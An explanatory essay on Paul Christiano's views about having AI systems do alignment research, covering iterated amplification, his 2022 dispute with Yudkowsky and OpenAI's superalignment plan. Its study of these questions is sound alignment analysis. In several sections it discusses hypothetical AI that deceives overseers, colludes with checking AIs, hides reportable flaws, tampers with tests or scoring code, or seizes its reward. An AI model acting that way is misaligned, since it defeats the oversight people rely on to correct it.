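# Paul Christiano on delegating alignment research to AI systems

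## Why AI systems might do alignment research: Christiano's view up to 2021

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has long thought that AI systems will do most of the work of making later, stronger ones safe. If he is right, people only need to solve enough of the problem in advance that the first very capable systems can help with the rest before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous.

Christiano wants those systems to be aligned, a word he uses narrowly. He told Filan (2021), host of the podcast AXRP, that an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want it to do. An aligned system can still be clumsy or misinformed, because the definition doesn't cover how good a system is at its job. He worries about a world in which machines do nearly all the important thinking but are trying to do something other than what people want. People would have no comparable way of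 getting things done, and after a while they would have no means of taking back control.

Christiano took a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley and then worked at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team that aligned language models. He left, largely to go back to theory, and set up the Alignment Research Center. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread from spring 2021, he named two candidates for the work he was proudest of: making reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) practical, and a line of theory that led to a proposal called iterated amplification.

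In RLHF, a person looks at two attempts at a task and says which is better. A model learns to predict such judgements, and training then pushes the AI system towards attempts that the predictor scores highly. The method needs a person who can tell which attempt is better. That is easy enough for a short email but very hard for an infrastructure bill, which is Christiano's example, and a thousand readers would not help much.

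One way around this is to wait and judge by results, which makes judging easier but also gives the AI system more room to manipulate whatever the judge will look at. Christiano imagined a system that writes emails to a friend of his. He could rate each email before it is sent (a version of what was later called process-based supervision), after the friend replies, or three years later, based on how the emails affected the friendship. In 2018 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that refusing on principle every proposal people cannot follow would mean giving up a large part of what AI could do. His example was an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator on grounds no physicist understands.

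Alignment research can have the same problem. Someone reading a proposal for a training method may be unable to tell whether the method would still work on a system much more capable than any that exists.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano proposed making the judge stronger as the AI system gets stronger. At the start of training, the system is weak enough for a person to supervise alone. Once its abilities approach those of a person, the person uses several copies of it as assistants in supervising it. Training with this better supervision produces a better system, copies of that system become the new assistants, and the process repeats.

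Suppose the question is whether a new training method makes a language model more honest, and no one person could settle it in the time available. The person in charge asks one copy of the current model to check whether any test questions also occur in the training data. Another copy recalculates the statistics, and a third looks for answers that are true but evasive. The person reads the reports, asks follow-up questions and reaches a verdict. This takes time and money, but the verdict is better than the person or any single copy would have reached alone. Training then rewards a new model for reaching verdicts of that quality in one go. Copies of the new model help with a harder question, such as which of two methods would keep a much larger model honest.

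Let H be the person and A<sub>n</sub> the system after n rounds. In the next round, H and several copies of A<sub>n</sub> act as a team of overseers, and training under that team produces A<sub>n+1</sub>. If A<sub>n</sub> is aligned, A<sub>n+1</sub> will be aligned too, provided that the team is trying to do what H wants, that it is smarter than the system it trains, and that training gives A<sub>n+1</sub> the same aim instead of producing something that merely looks good to the team. By the late rounds the person contributes little, and a few copies of the system do most of the overseeing of their successor.

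This scheme already involves delegation. People align the first useful system, and each system then does a share of the work of aligning the next. The first system has to be honest and competent enough to help judge a system slightly better than itself, but it does not have to be safe at the level of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything. The assistants in iterated amplification still supply judgement within a procedure that people designed, and having AI systems invent better procedures is a further step.

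By 2021 Christiano also recognized limits to the scheme. It requires every task to break down into pieces that the assistants can do, but some knowledge can't be reached this way. For example, splitting a question into smaller ones won't reveal the height of the Eiffel Tower, which someone has to measure. A neural network learns a vast number of such facts in training. Christiano told Filan about one possible fix, having the training process write a reference manual for the human overseers, but he thought it was hopeless if the manual had to be in ordinary text.

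His own research had moved on to a more ambitious goal, which was to find an algorithm that performs nearly as well as unaligned AI and for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with the AI killing everyone. He put the odds of finding one at about 50-50 and said that most people around him thought it much less likely. This programme does not depend on AI systems doing alignment research, because if it worked, people would have the solution on paper first.

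### Handing over the work

Christiano's oldest statement about delegation is probably *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an undated post from his blog, available on Arbital. It addresses only the problem of how an AI system that modifies itself or builds a successor can be sure of keeping its goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, treated this as a central question, but Christiano thought it could wait. Suppose an AI system A shares our values, estimates things as well as we do, and is considering whether to build a successor B. A can estimate how good the world would be with B in it, as it would any other quantity, and its estimate will not be predictably too high or too low. A will therefore weigh the risk about as well as we would, so Christiano concluded that the problem can be "straightforwardly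 delegated to machine intelligences".

Christiano also argued that the relevant number of modifications is in the tens. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply capability more than thirteenfold (1.3<sup>10</sup> ≈ 13.8), by which point the systems doing the work have surpassed what the original designers contributed. MIRI's worry would be stronger if a system went through billions of modifications, any of which might corrupt its goals.

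That helps less than it might seem to. If each of ten handovers had a 95 per cent chance of preserving alignment, and the failures were independent, all ten would succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. Christiano would reply that failures of related changes are highly correlated, which improves the odds that every handover succeeds for a given reliability per step, and that earlier versions can watch their successors. Both points are fair, but the larger gap is that the setup assumes A shares our values.

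In his 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano described the handover as the end state of iterated amplification, with the AI overseeing itself. He also gave a reason for not counting on a long pause in which people finish the work alone: whoever first builds very capable AI will probably do so in a world already full of AI that is almost as good, and competitors will leave them little time.

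A year later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), he said his research was meant to be useful to human researchers and also to "help the future AI align the next AI". He aimed to leave the next generation of researchers, mostly AIs, in roughly as good a position as the present one. If an aligned AI later built a misaligned one, he considered that the first AI's failure and outside his own task. This division of labour is a little convenient, but he defended it by arguing that someone much smarter, with detailed knowledge of the systems involved, would be working on the later problem, so work done now is less likely to decide the outcome.

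In his conversation with Filan, published on 2 December 2021, Christiano predicted that most alignment work would happen inside the enormous projects that build the most advanced AI, and that AI systems would do a lot of it. Before the end, he said, "almost all of it is done by AIs". Of these statements, this is the earliest dated one that is explicitly a forecast about alignment work as a whole, since the 2019 remark is about the purpose of his research and the undated post is about one problem.

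Christiano's view that AI systems might do alignment research rests on how fast he expected AI to progress. He reasoned that if human researchers double the productivity of AI systems every year, and AI systems then become as good as the humans at this research, the workforce has in effect doubled, so the next doubling takes perhaps six months to a year rather than a week. His best guess was that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete; he thought Yudkowsky would say there was a good chance of a single month. Over a few years, a very large number of AI workers could do a great deal of alignment research and people could look at some of it, whereas in a month they could look at hardly any. Even so, Christiano was not sure that this picture made him much more optimistic. He considered how effectively those AI systems would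 work on alignment to be one of the key open questions.

### A forecast, a piece of advice and a technical claim

Christiano is predicting here that AI systems will do much of the alignment work. This prediction is separate from the advice that people should plan on it and choose their own work accordingly, and from the technical claim that existing methods can align the first helpers well enough for the job. For example, someone could accept the prediction and still think the result will be a disaster.

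By the end of 2021, Christiano had made the forecast explicitly, but he had advised leaving only certain problems, such as stable self-improvement, to later and more capable researchers. In the same answer as the forecast, he said that alignment work done by humans far in advance still matters a lot, because institutions may be in disarray when the time comes and research is hard to scale up quickly.

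Christiano told Filan that one of his main uncertainties was whether existing best practice would be enough, or would at least allow time for AI to take over the alignment problem. He thought it fairly plausible that current methods would suffice if used by a competent team that cared enough. He also said it was not clear that anyone had a strategy for building aligned AI of ever-increasing ability.

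The 2021 thread gives some idea of what "current methods" meant. Christiano expected that if a sudden jump in computing power had made AI risky that year, laboratories would have used RLHF with the best evaluations they could find. They would also have used adversarial training, which means searching for situations in which a model misbehaves and training it on them. He expected moderate help from amplification and from debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. He saw a modest chance that examining the inside of a trained model would reveal a serious problem in time. He thought these methods might help, but did not claim they would be enough.

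### Who aligns the helper?

An AI system that does alignment research has to be aligned before anyone can rely on its results, and aligning it is the problem it was supposed to solve. MIRI's researchers raised a version of this objection to iterated amplification. Christiano told AI Impacts that they saw no reason why the combined agent, a person plus copies of a model, should be aligned at all, and that they thought the scheme merely moved the core difficulty elsewhere. He agreed that something remained to be shown, but not that anyone had identified a core difficulty that every approach must run into.

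Christiano argued for the idea by analogy with breeding. He thought that trying to breed an animal modestly smarter than humans that was also docile and friendly might well work. MIRI replied that such an animal would not stay friendly through radical changes in its intelligence or situation. Christiano did not see why it had to, since it only needed to help breed the next generation, which would be slightly smarter and still friendly. As he understood it, MIRI expected the process to go a little more wrong with each generation. He found it plausible that each generation would bring smarter minds to the task of keeping the process on track, but admitted that it was very hard to know.

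In his conversation with Filan, Christiano gave another answer, which doesn't require a fully aligned helper. An employee who cares only about good performance reviews can still do excellent work, as long as the reviewer can recognise it. A similar AI system could come up with good ideas and point out problems. But Christiano also described how this arrangement goes wrong. Each time the system cheats, people catch it and start judging its work over a longer period. This works until the only ways left to cheat are ones that nobody gets the chance to correct. By then, people may be relying entirely on other AI systems to check the work, and those systems also aim only for good reviews. The comparison with an employee therefore fits the first AI helpers but fits poorly for the systems they help build.

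Filan asked whether AI could help with alignment before people had learned to train it on work they cannot evaluate. Christiano said it was very unclear. He hoped that AI might transform the world while still reasoning in ways people could follow, only much faster, and he thought fast, understandable reasoning was more powerful than most people do.

Christiano also doubted that all misaligned systems would hide their misalignment until it was too late. Some would presumably cheat in small, visible ways first, and researchers could learn from those cases. MIRI was more pessimistic. As Christiano summarised its view, intelligence and goals come together, so a system clever enough to be useful would already have its own aims. The case for delegating alignment research then depends on whether AI can become good enough at it to matter while people can still check its work, which Christiano and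 Yudkowsky argued about in 2022.

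## The 2022 dispute with Yudkowsky: does useful help come before danger?

Yudkowsky doubted that any AI system could be strong enough to solve the alignment problem and still weak enough for people to use safely. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives about forty reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Christiano replied on 19 June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He stated most of the disagreements without arguing for them, so readers have to infer some of his reasoning.

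### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky would settle for a powerful AI that does something decisive with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also does not think alignment is impossible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work.

Yudkowsky thinks the alignment problem is so deadly because people have to get it right on the first critical try. Researchers can learn from the failures of weak systems, but a misaligned system above some level of ability would kill everyone. Methods that worked on weaker systems therefore have to work on the first dangerous one, and he expects that they won't. A system starts behaving well to deceive its operators only once it is clever enough to try, and other problems may appear only once it has a real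 chance of taking over. If ability rises sharply, many of these problems would appear at about the same time.

Staying with weak systems doesn't solve this, because other developers catch up. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The leader has to use its AI to stop them, which he calls a pivotal act. His example is destroying every GPU, the kind of chip that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be. He thinks no weak and safe AI could do anything comparable, and gives the example of a sponge, which is safe but can't stop other developers.

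Yudkowsky also argues that people can't make a dangerous system safe by checking its work before using it. A plan that beats anything people could devise must draw on facts they don't know, so they can't work out all its effects. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold. A clever enough system could also choose its outputs to deceive whoever reads them. If people set a second AI to check the first, the two could strike a deal. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that secretly wants to make staples agrees to split the universe with the AI checking its designs, which secretly wants to make paperclips.

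If all this is right, delegating alignment research can't work. An AI too weak to be dangerous wouldn't find a solution that humans can't find themselves, and an AI strong enough to find one could give us a flawed solution that nobody can tell from a good one.

MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 restatement, draws this conclusion explicitly and calls plans to align superintelligence using unaligned AIs "unsound". MIRI argues that RLHF breaks down once AI works on problems whose solutions people can't fully understand. It also doubts that researchers in a well-funded crash programme could tell a correct solution from a fatal one. Few people have the expertise, identifying them requires the same expertise, and researchers have strong incentives to oversell their favourite proposals. If AI systems wrote the proposals, the same few experts would have many more to judge. MIRI wants governments to halt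 progress towards superintelligence and thinks aligning it could easily take several generations of researchers.

### Learning before the critical try

Christiano accepts much of this. He agrees that AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, that this may look like a sudden coup, and that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks people can learn a lot beforehand. Researchers can build toy models of alignment failures and deliberately study deception before it appears by itself. He worries more that nothing forces a company to do this work, since it can probably build valuable products without solving alignment.

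Yudkowsky had allowed for such experiments. He thinks they help only if researchers foresee every important problem, reproduce each one in the right form, and find solutions that still work on a far more capable system. Christiano doesn't show that researchers can do all three. He replies that deception comes first, because if researchers fail to solve it, everyone dies anyway, and if they succeed, they can go on to study the other problems.

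### Self-improvement and pivotal acts

In disagreement 4, Christiano argues that AI will improve AI the way people do, through research and development. An AI system will suggest an experiment, run it and keep what works, and later systems will gradually get better at this, without any particular level of intelligence setting off an intelligence explosion. He infers that AI systems won't become extremely fast at improving themselves before they can make superhuman contributions to other fields, including alignment research.

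This assumes that skill at AI research and skill at alignment research develop at the same time. Developers can train an AI system directly to lower a language model's error rate, because they can measure the result. Few results in alignment research can be measured that way. AI could therefore become very good at AI research while staying mediocre at alignment research, even if it improves gradually at both.

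A commenter worried instead that each round of improvement could be much quicker, since people can't easily enlarge their brains but AI has no such limit. Christiano replied that AI improving AI would look a lot like "humans improving AI over time". He expected further improvements to take months or years, most likely years.

If progress is gradual, no single action has to save the world, and in disagreement 5 Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. Aligned AI systems can reduce the danger in smaller ways, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. Free energy means, roughly, easy gains that nobody has taken yet, such as control of poorly defended computers. In disagreement 6, he adds that a laboratory able to impose a ban on powerful computers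 could impose anything else too, so states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence.

Another commenter replied that people will restrict an aligned AI in ways that nobody can restrict a runaway one. They may not trust it to secure their nuclear weapons, or may refuse to release defensive nanobots that harm wildlife and cross national borders. Some attacks, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, use opportunities that no human would want to take first. This is a serious objection to the point about free energy. The point about alignment research also has a gap, because a better method protects the world only if careless developers use it too.

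### Help before danger

Delegation depends most on disagreement 7, where Christiano says Yudkowsky is probably wrong about how useful AI will become, for alignment and other tasks, before it is catastrophically dangerous. He expects AI systems to generate ideas, identify problems with them and suggest changes, at first in a small way, well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can, they should be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Christiano concedes that this doesn't make the problem go away, and asks, "if humans don't solve alignment, then why think AIs will solve it?"

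Both halves of this can be true, as in the following invented example. A work-year is what a field achieves in one year without AI help. Suppose capabilities research is 8 work-years from catastrophic danger, alignment needs 12, and AI begins to help after year 4. At that point danger is 4 work-years away and alignment still needs 8.

| Speed-up after year 4 | Danger arrives | Alignment work done by then | Shortfall |
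|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 8 | 8 work-years | 4 work-years |
| Both fields fourfold | Year 5 | 8 work-years | 4 work-years |
| Capabilities only, fourfold | Year 5 | 5 work-years | 7 work-years |
| Capabilities fourfold, alignment eightfold | Year 5 | 12 work-years | None |

If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, alignment ends up as far behind as it would with no help, and the failure comes three years sooner. This supports Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, since fast self-improvement doesn't increase the shortfall in that case. It also shows why he says help is not a solution. Alignment has twice as much work left as capabilities, so it is ready in time only if AI speeds it up at least twice as much.

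How much faster alignment research must go than capabilities research depends on when AI starts helping. If help began after year 2, alignment would have 10 work-years left and capabilities 6, so alignment would need to go about 1.7 times as fast. If it began after year 6, alignment would have 6 left and capabilities 2, so alignment would need to go three times as fast. Developers could also create this advantage by holding capabilities research back. If help began after year 4 and made capabilities research twice as fast and alignment research four times as fast, both would finish in year 6.

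The example leaves out some points against Christiano. Governments don't work four times faster when AI does, and in the second row they have five years to react instead of eight. Some alignment problems may also appear only in systems close to the dangerous level, in which case researchers couldn't do all twelve work-years in advance.

In disagreement 7, Christiano gives no argument that AI will speed up alignment research as much as capabilities research, let alone twice as much. The early skills he lists are useful in both fields. But to make progress with them, someone has to recognise which new ideas are good, and that can be very hard in alignment research.

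### Is checking easier than producing?

Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't check an AI's work "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He argues in disagreement 19 that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. Jan Leike, who went on to lead OpenAI's superalignment team, later used the same argument.

Mathematics is the clearest case of work that is easier to check than to produce. Finding a proof can take years, but if it is written in a formal language, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the author. Code with good tests comes close, because anyone can run the tests. Someone still has to state the right theorem or write the right tests, and a program that passes every test can still fail on an input nobody thought of.

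Proofs that people check by reading are less secure. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found an honest mistake in it.

Some alignment research is easy to check. If an AI system proposes a way to stop a small model from lying on a set of test questions, researchers can try it. But they can't safely test whether the method will still work on a model much smarter than its supervisors, so they have to rely on an argument that it will. The thirteenth-century reader in Yudkowsky's air conditioner example could build the machine and feel the cold air without understanding it, but a failed trial of a superintelligence may leave no chance to try again. Judging the argument requires knowing which questions to ask, and that may take most of the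 expertise needed to write it.

Deliberate flaws are even harder to catch than honest mistakes. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the mistakes in honest research, a system that is trying to get a flaw past them, and can predict what they miss, will choose one from the other 10 per cent. Christiano argues in disagreement 3 that training rewards impressive-looking work and so weeds out systems that hide their abilities. That helps against a system that holds back, but a flawed argument for safety can look as impressive as a sound one.

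Checking may still be easier than producing in these cases, but delegation also requires people to check well enough to catch a fatal mistake. Christiano's appeal to experience in other fields is good evidence against Yudkowsky's blanket claim that no decisive output could be checkable. It is weak evidence that people can check arguments that a method will work on far smarter systems, because people in those fields rarely have to get such a judgement right without testing it first.

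### Setting AI systems against each other

AI systems can help people with the checking. In disagreement 24, Christiano responds to the worry that these systems would cooperate against their overseers. He says realistic proposals needn't rely on what the systems want, because developers can keep searching until training produces an AI that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals.

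Suppose one AI system proposes a training method, and a second earns a reward whenever it points out a flaw that a person can then confirm. If the second system stays silent to protect the first, training will favour versions of it that speak up. Yudkowsky has to explain why the silent critic in his story about staples and paperclips would survive training. Christiano says that Yudkowsky's conclusion requires both that the AI systems will cooperate with each other and that nothing people could train them to do will work as a check, but that Yudkowsky switches back and forth between the two claims.

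This works only if people can recognise a good objection. If they reward objections that are persuasive but wrong, training will produce critics that are good at making them. A critic might also point out every flaw during training, then keep quiet later in the one case that matters. Training can correct that only if someone finds out in time.

Yudkowsky would add that AI systems able to do such research could also manipulate the person judging them. Christiano answers in disagreement 25 that AI could become superhuman at research before persuasion. Developers would train it mainly for research, give it research tools and have many copies work together, whereas a debater trying to manipulate a judge often works alone. He also expects, very weakly, that AI's natural advantage lies in research, because research is far from anything humans evolved to do.

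He admits that, for minds with roughly human abilities, it "could easily go either way". The comparison also leaves out RLHF, which gives a system some practice in pleasing the judge. And the system only has to get one bad result past the people reading it, which doesn't require being superhuman at persuasion in general.

### What Christiano did not rely on

In disagreement 21, Christiano wrote that most points on the list, including the two just before it, weren't part of his "central alignment hopes or plans". One of those two is the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. His research focused on cases where almost everything goes badly, but he thought much of humanity's chance of survival lay in easier worlds, where any of several hopes might be enough.

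Christiano also retracted one of his stronger claims. Disagreement 22 originally said that AI's speed and low cost would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before AI had a superhuman understanding of much of the world. A commenter objected that this was a very high bar, and Christiano agreed that his claim was incorrect. He now thought that people would probably still have something to add while AI systems were subhuman in many ways, but he still thought AI's contribution might be large relative to theirs.

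The retraction matters for speed as well as for who gets the credit. If people still do a fifth of the work at their old pace, and the rest has to wait for them, even infinitely fast AI can't speed up the whole by more than five times. For the eightfold speed-up in the last row of the table, people could do at most an eighth of the work. Capabilities research would have a similar limit if it also needed people, so it again matters which field needs them more.

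### How much time there would be

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who sympathizes more with Yudkowsky, reviewed the dispute in a December 2023 comment under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. She traced it to three main sources: the expected speed of AI progress, attitudes to aligning AI built with existing methods, and standards of argument. She attributed several of the numbered disagreements, including 4 and 7, to differing views on speed.

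Kosoy thought that smooth progress could still speed up abruptly. If better AI makes research faster, so that the level of AI technology, x, follows dx/dt = x<sup>2</sup>, then progress starts slowly and grows to infinity in a finite time, without any jump. Christiano had earlier favoured a curve of this kind. Kosoy added a second curve, for AI designed specifically to improve itself, which starts below the first, catches up, and then climbs much more steeply.

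For example, suppose the first curve would reach infinity in year 20. In year 8 the second approach catches up with the first, and from then on it makes progress four times as fast from the same level of technology, so that dx/dt = 4x<sup>2</sup>. The level of AI doesn't jump in year 8, but the time remaining falls from twelve years to three. A laboratory that planned to delegate alignment research over those twelve years would lose nine of them with little warning. Kosoy's model shows that this can happen under gradual progress, though it gives no evidence that a second curve exists.

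Christiano expected the step from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisable world to take years rather than decades, but saw "a real chance that it's months". In the comments he put the probability of a singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world, at about 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. One commenter, who mostly agreed with him but expected it sooner, thought that a 50 per cent chance by 2030 was also a reason to expect a faster transition and less useful alignment progress beforehand.

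People still disagree about how much a few years of work with near-human AI would help. A commenter on MIRI's 2025 statement, *The Problem*, thought that three years of such work before AI became obviously superintelligent would make takeover look about three times less likely. Commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* were still arguing over whether Yudkowsky had ever predicted self-improvement within days or months, or had only refused to rule it out.

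Speed does less to explain the dispute about checking. With more time, researchers could run more experiments and read more of what AI systems write, but they would still have to decide whether a method that works on systems they can safely test will work on the first one that is too dangerous to test.

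## OpenAI's superalignment plan and Christiano's comments on it, 2022 to 2024

In August 2022, two months after Christiano answered Yudkowsky, OpenAI made delegation its plan for alignment. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu described the plan in *Our approach to alignment research*. They knew of no solution that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought one would be very hard to find. They proposed instead to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, align it well enough to trust it with the job, and let it work on the rest of the problem.

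The plan had a lot in common with Christiano's ideas, but it was not his, and he had already left OpenAI. It started from RLHF and, like iterated amplification, used AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones. OpenAI mainly pursued recursive reward modelling, which is closely related to iterated amplification. In this method, each newly trained system helps people judge harder work. Leike had worked on it at DeepMind.

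OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, made the plan much more ambitious. A new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would try within four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It would first build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on a vast scale. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date.

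Leike explained the details to Filan that month in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He wanted to know within two years which techniques could align the automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building it within three. That left about a year for the automated researcher to help align superintelligence. He expected AI to take over the work task by task, and wanted it to do 99 or even 99.9 per cent of the tasks, because the tasks left to people limit how much the research can speed up. The team had about 20 members. Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually succeed at 85 per cent, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier.

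### Aligning the first helper

The team planned to put most of its own work into making the automated researcher trustworthy. The plan relied on scalable oversight, using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In the simplest version, one model criticises another's work. In an early OpenAI experiment, a model's critiques helped people find about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries.

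Leike also wanted to know whether a critic model was failing to mention flaws it could detect. Researchers can plant a subtle flaw in a good answer and train a model to tell the two versions apart. They then ask the model for a critique and see how often it mentions the flaw. If it picks out the flawed version 90 per cent of the time but mentions the flaw only 50 per cent of the time, it is detecting flaws that it doesn't report. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, his December 2022 case for the plan, Leike reported that OpenAI had found a surprisingly small gap between the two rates. He was worried, though, that the gap did not shrink as models got larger.

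Filan pointed out that training might produce critics whose objections merely sound good, and that people would then use those critics to train the next ones. Leike agreed that this was a serious concern and proposed training a deceptive model on purpose to see whether the oversight caught it.

Nobody can look at everything that millions of AI workers do, so the team also studied how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. It divided existing sets of problems into those a small model could solve and those it couldn't, and tried to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole set. Evidence from earlier models was mixed. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT almost entirely on English instructions, and it also followed instructions in other languages. But when OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, users could get around the refusals by asking it to play a role. Leike didn't know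 why the first kind of training carried over and the second didn't.

The plan also called for automated interpretability, the use of AI to work out what happens inside another AI system. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain what each neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 responds to, and a language model to score the explanations. Most of the explanations weren't very good. Leike still thought the approach promising because it could cover a whole model, but he considered interpretability neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment.

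Finally, the team would build misaligned models to test its methods. It might train a model to get people to say a certain catchphrase while hiding that goal, then check whether the other techniques exposed it. The goal is harmless, so the model would do no damage if the techniques failed.

Christiano recommended similar experiments in an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. In his example, researchers train a system to want paperclips, teach it how its training works, and then train it to collect apples. A system that still wants paperclips might collect apples while it believes it is in training, then go back to paperclips. If researchers can produce this behaviour, they can find out which methods detect it. He thought that making sure someone put enough effort into such work was among the most important things people worried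 about misalignment could do.

### Judging proposals or judging results

Christiano commented on the plan in an online discussion of the announcement in July 2023. He agreed with most of Leike's claims in the December 2022 post, but found Leike's reasons for optimism one-sided because they counted successes that Christiano would have strongly expected anyway and left out what hadn't worked well yet.

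RLHF's success is only weak evidence that alignment is easy if one expected RLHF to work either way. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and gives RLHF a 90 per cent chance of working on current models if alignment is easy and an 80 per cent chance if it is hard. When RLHF works, their probability that alignment is easy should rise only from 50 to about 53 per cent. Leike had thought it reasonably likely that RLHF wouldn't work at all, so its success changed his view more.

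Christiano and Leike disagreed mainly about how to reward an AI system for research. Christiano preferred process-based supervision, in which overseers judge a proposed action before anyone carries it out. As he understood Leike, OpenAI would rely more on outcome-based supervision, in which overseers judge the system by its results.

Suppose a system is asked to make a language model more honest and proposes an odd change to the training data. Under process-based supervision, researchers read the proposal and reward the system if they find it sound. The reward doesn't depend on the result of trying the change, so the system gains nothing by tampering with the experiment. But the system may have learned from thousands of earlier runs that such changes work, without being able to explain why. The researchers would then reject the proposal, and training would steer the system towards ideas they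 already understand. A less careful laboratory that tried the change would get ahead of them.

Under outcome-based supervision, the researchers make the change and reward the system according to how honest the new model is on a test. This rewards the odd idea if it works, but it also rewards anything else that raises the score. The system could slip the test questions into the training data or edit the scoring program. If it were capable enough, it could take over the computers that record its reward. Christiano worried that this could lead to an abrupt takeover, because seizing control would bring the highest reward. He told Patel that GPT-4, with some help from researchers, was already about capable enough to show weak examples of such behaviour.

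Christiano didn't think process-based supervision was entirely safe either. If supervising a system's process works much worse than judging its results, the system evidently understands things its overseers don't, which may make it more likely to be deceiving them.

In 2023 Christiano thought neither problem was large yet, because judging proposals was a small burden in most fields and the risk of takeover would stay small in the near future. He thought it "very plausible" that people could get "huge amounts of research" out of AI systems before that risk became significant. This forecast is more direct than anything in his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. But he expected the risk to become large eventually, and people would then need new breakthroughs, process-based supervision, or luck in how AI systems generalize. In the meantime he wanted OpenAI to measure what its systems could do, whether they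 might try to take over, and how well its security would hold, so that it could adjust the mix of the two kinds of supervision.

Leike thought process-based supervision might take much more of people's time. He put more hope in AI systems that report every problem they detect in another system's work. But he was willing to give up some performance for safety. He told Filan that an automated alignment researcher doesn't have to compete in a market, so it can be much less efficient than the best system OpenAI could build, as long as it is useful and trustworthy.

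That is true of the market for chatbots, but alignment research is also in a race with capabilities research. In the earlier example, alignment finished in time only if AI sped it up eightfold while speeding up capabilities fourfold. If safer supervision reduces the alignment speedup to fourfold and leaves the capabilities speedup unchanged, alignment again finishes too late. This slowdown matters less if the laboratory also holds back capabilities research.

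### Flaws that nobody can find

Christiano thought it unlikely that debate or iterated amplification would keep working indefinitely without major new ideas, in large part because of obfuscated arguments. In these, someone can hide a flaw so well that no overseer can find it, even with AI help.

For example, suppose an AI system argues in a thousand steps that a new training method is safe. Each step looks reasonable, but one is wrong. A second system, acting as a critic, correctly suspects that the conclusion is false, perhaps because similar methods have failed before. A human judge asks which step is wrong, but the critic can't identify it. If the judge accepts every argument in which the critic can't identify a flaw, some unsafe methods will pass. If the judge rejects every long argument that the critic doubts, a dishonest critic can block sound ones. Rewarding critics for finding flaws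 doesn't help much here, because even an honest critic would fail to find this one.

Leike's test with planted flaws might detect the problem without solving it. A model could be good at recognizing that an argument is wrong but bad at identifying the error, which would look the same as identifying the error and not reporting it. Researchers who trained it to report more of the errors it finds would then be addressing the wrong fault.

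Neither Christiano nor Leike thought this ruled out the plan. Christiano had so far seen little sign that it was a practical problem for aligning systems modestly smarter than people. Leike had never seen good reason to think that these methods would scale indefinitely, but he didn't expect the problem to hold up alignment research any time soon. This is a reasonable answer, since the plan only needed the methods to work until AI could find something better. But it means the first automated researchers would have to find the new ideas while people could still judge them. Christiano was working on those ideas himself.

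### Would it help the wrong side?

*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* supported the idea of AI research assistants but argued that making them the main source of alignment research was insufficient. It argued that Leike had to believe either that aligned systems would cost very little extra, or that OpenAI would have a large lead and the discipline to hold back until it had an adequate method.

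Leike expected AI companies to automate ordinary machine-learning work, such as writing and running experiments, regardless of what his team did. He saw his team's job as automating the rest, including deciding which experiments would be informative about alignment. He also argued that alignment research would gain more from automation than capabilities research would, because fewer people work on it.

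This last argument depends on how a company divides its AI workers between alignment and capabilities. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities. If AI makes each person ten times as productive, both fields speed up equally. But if the company has 5,000 AI workers, each as productive as a person, and gives alignment a fifth of them, alignment grows elevenfold (from 100 workers to 1,100) and capabilities only fivefold. If it gives alignment a fiftieth, alignment doubles while capabilities grow almost sixfold. Leike's argument therefore holds only if the company keeps giving alignment a large share. OpenAI had promised alignment a fifth of the computing power it had already bought or ordered. It made no promise about later purchases, though Leike was optimistic that he could get more.

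Christiano's interview with Patel bears on how long such a period might last. He put the chance that an intelligence explosion could happen through better software alone at about 50-50. The answer depends on whether doubling the research effort at least doubles the efficiency of AI. If it does, the more efficient AI can supply the next doubling of effort, and progress keeps speeding up. If each doubling of effort yields only 0.7 of a doubling in efficiency, the next round yields about half a doubling, and the process dies down unless people also build more chips. Christiano thought past progress might be a misleading guide because researchers had been getting more hardware all along.

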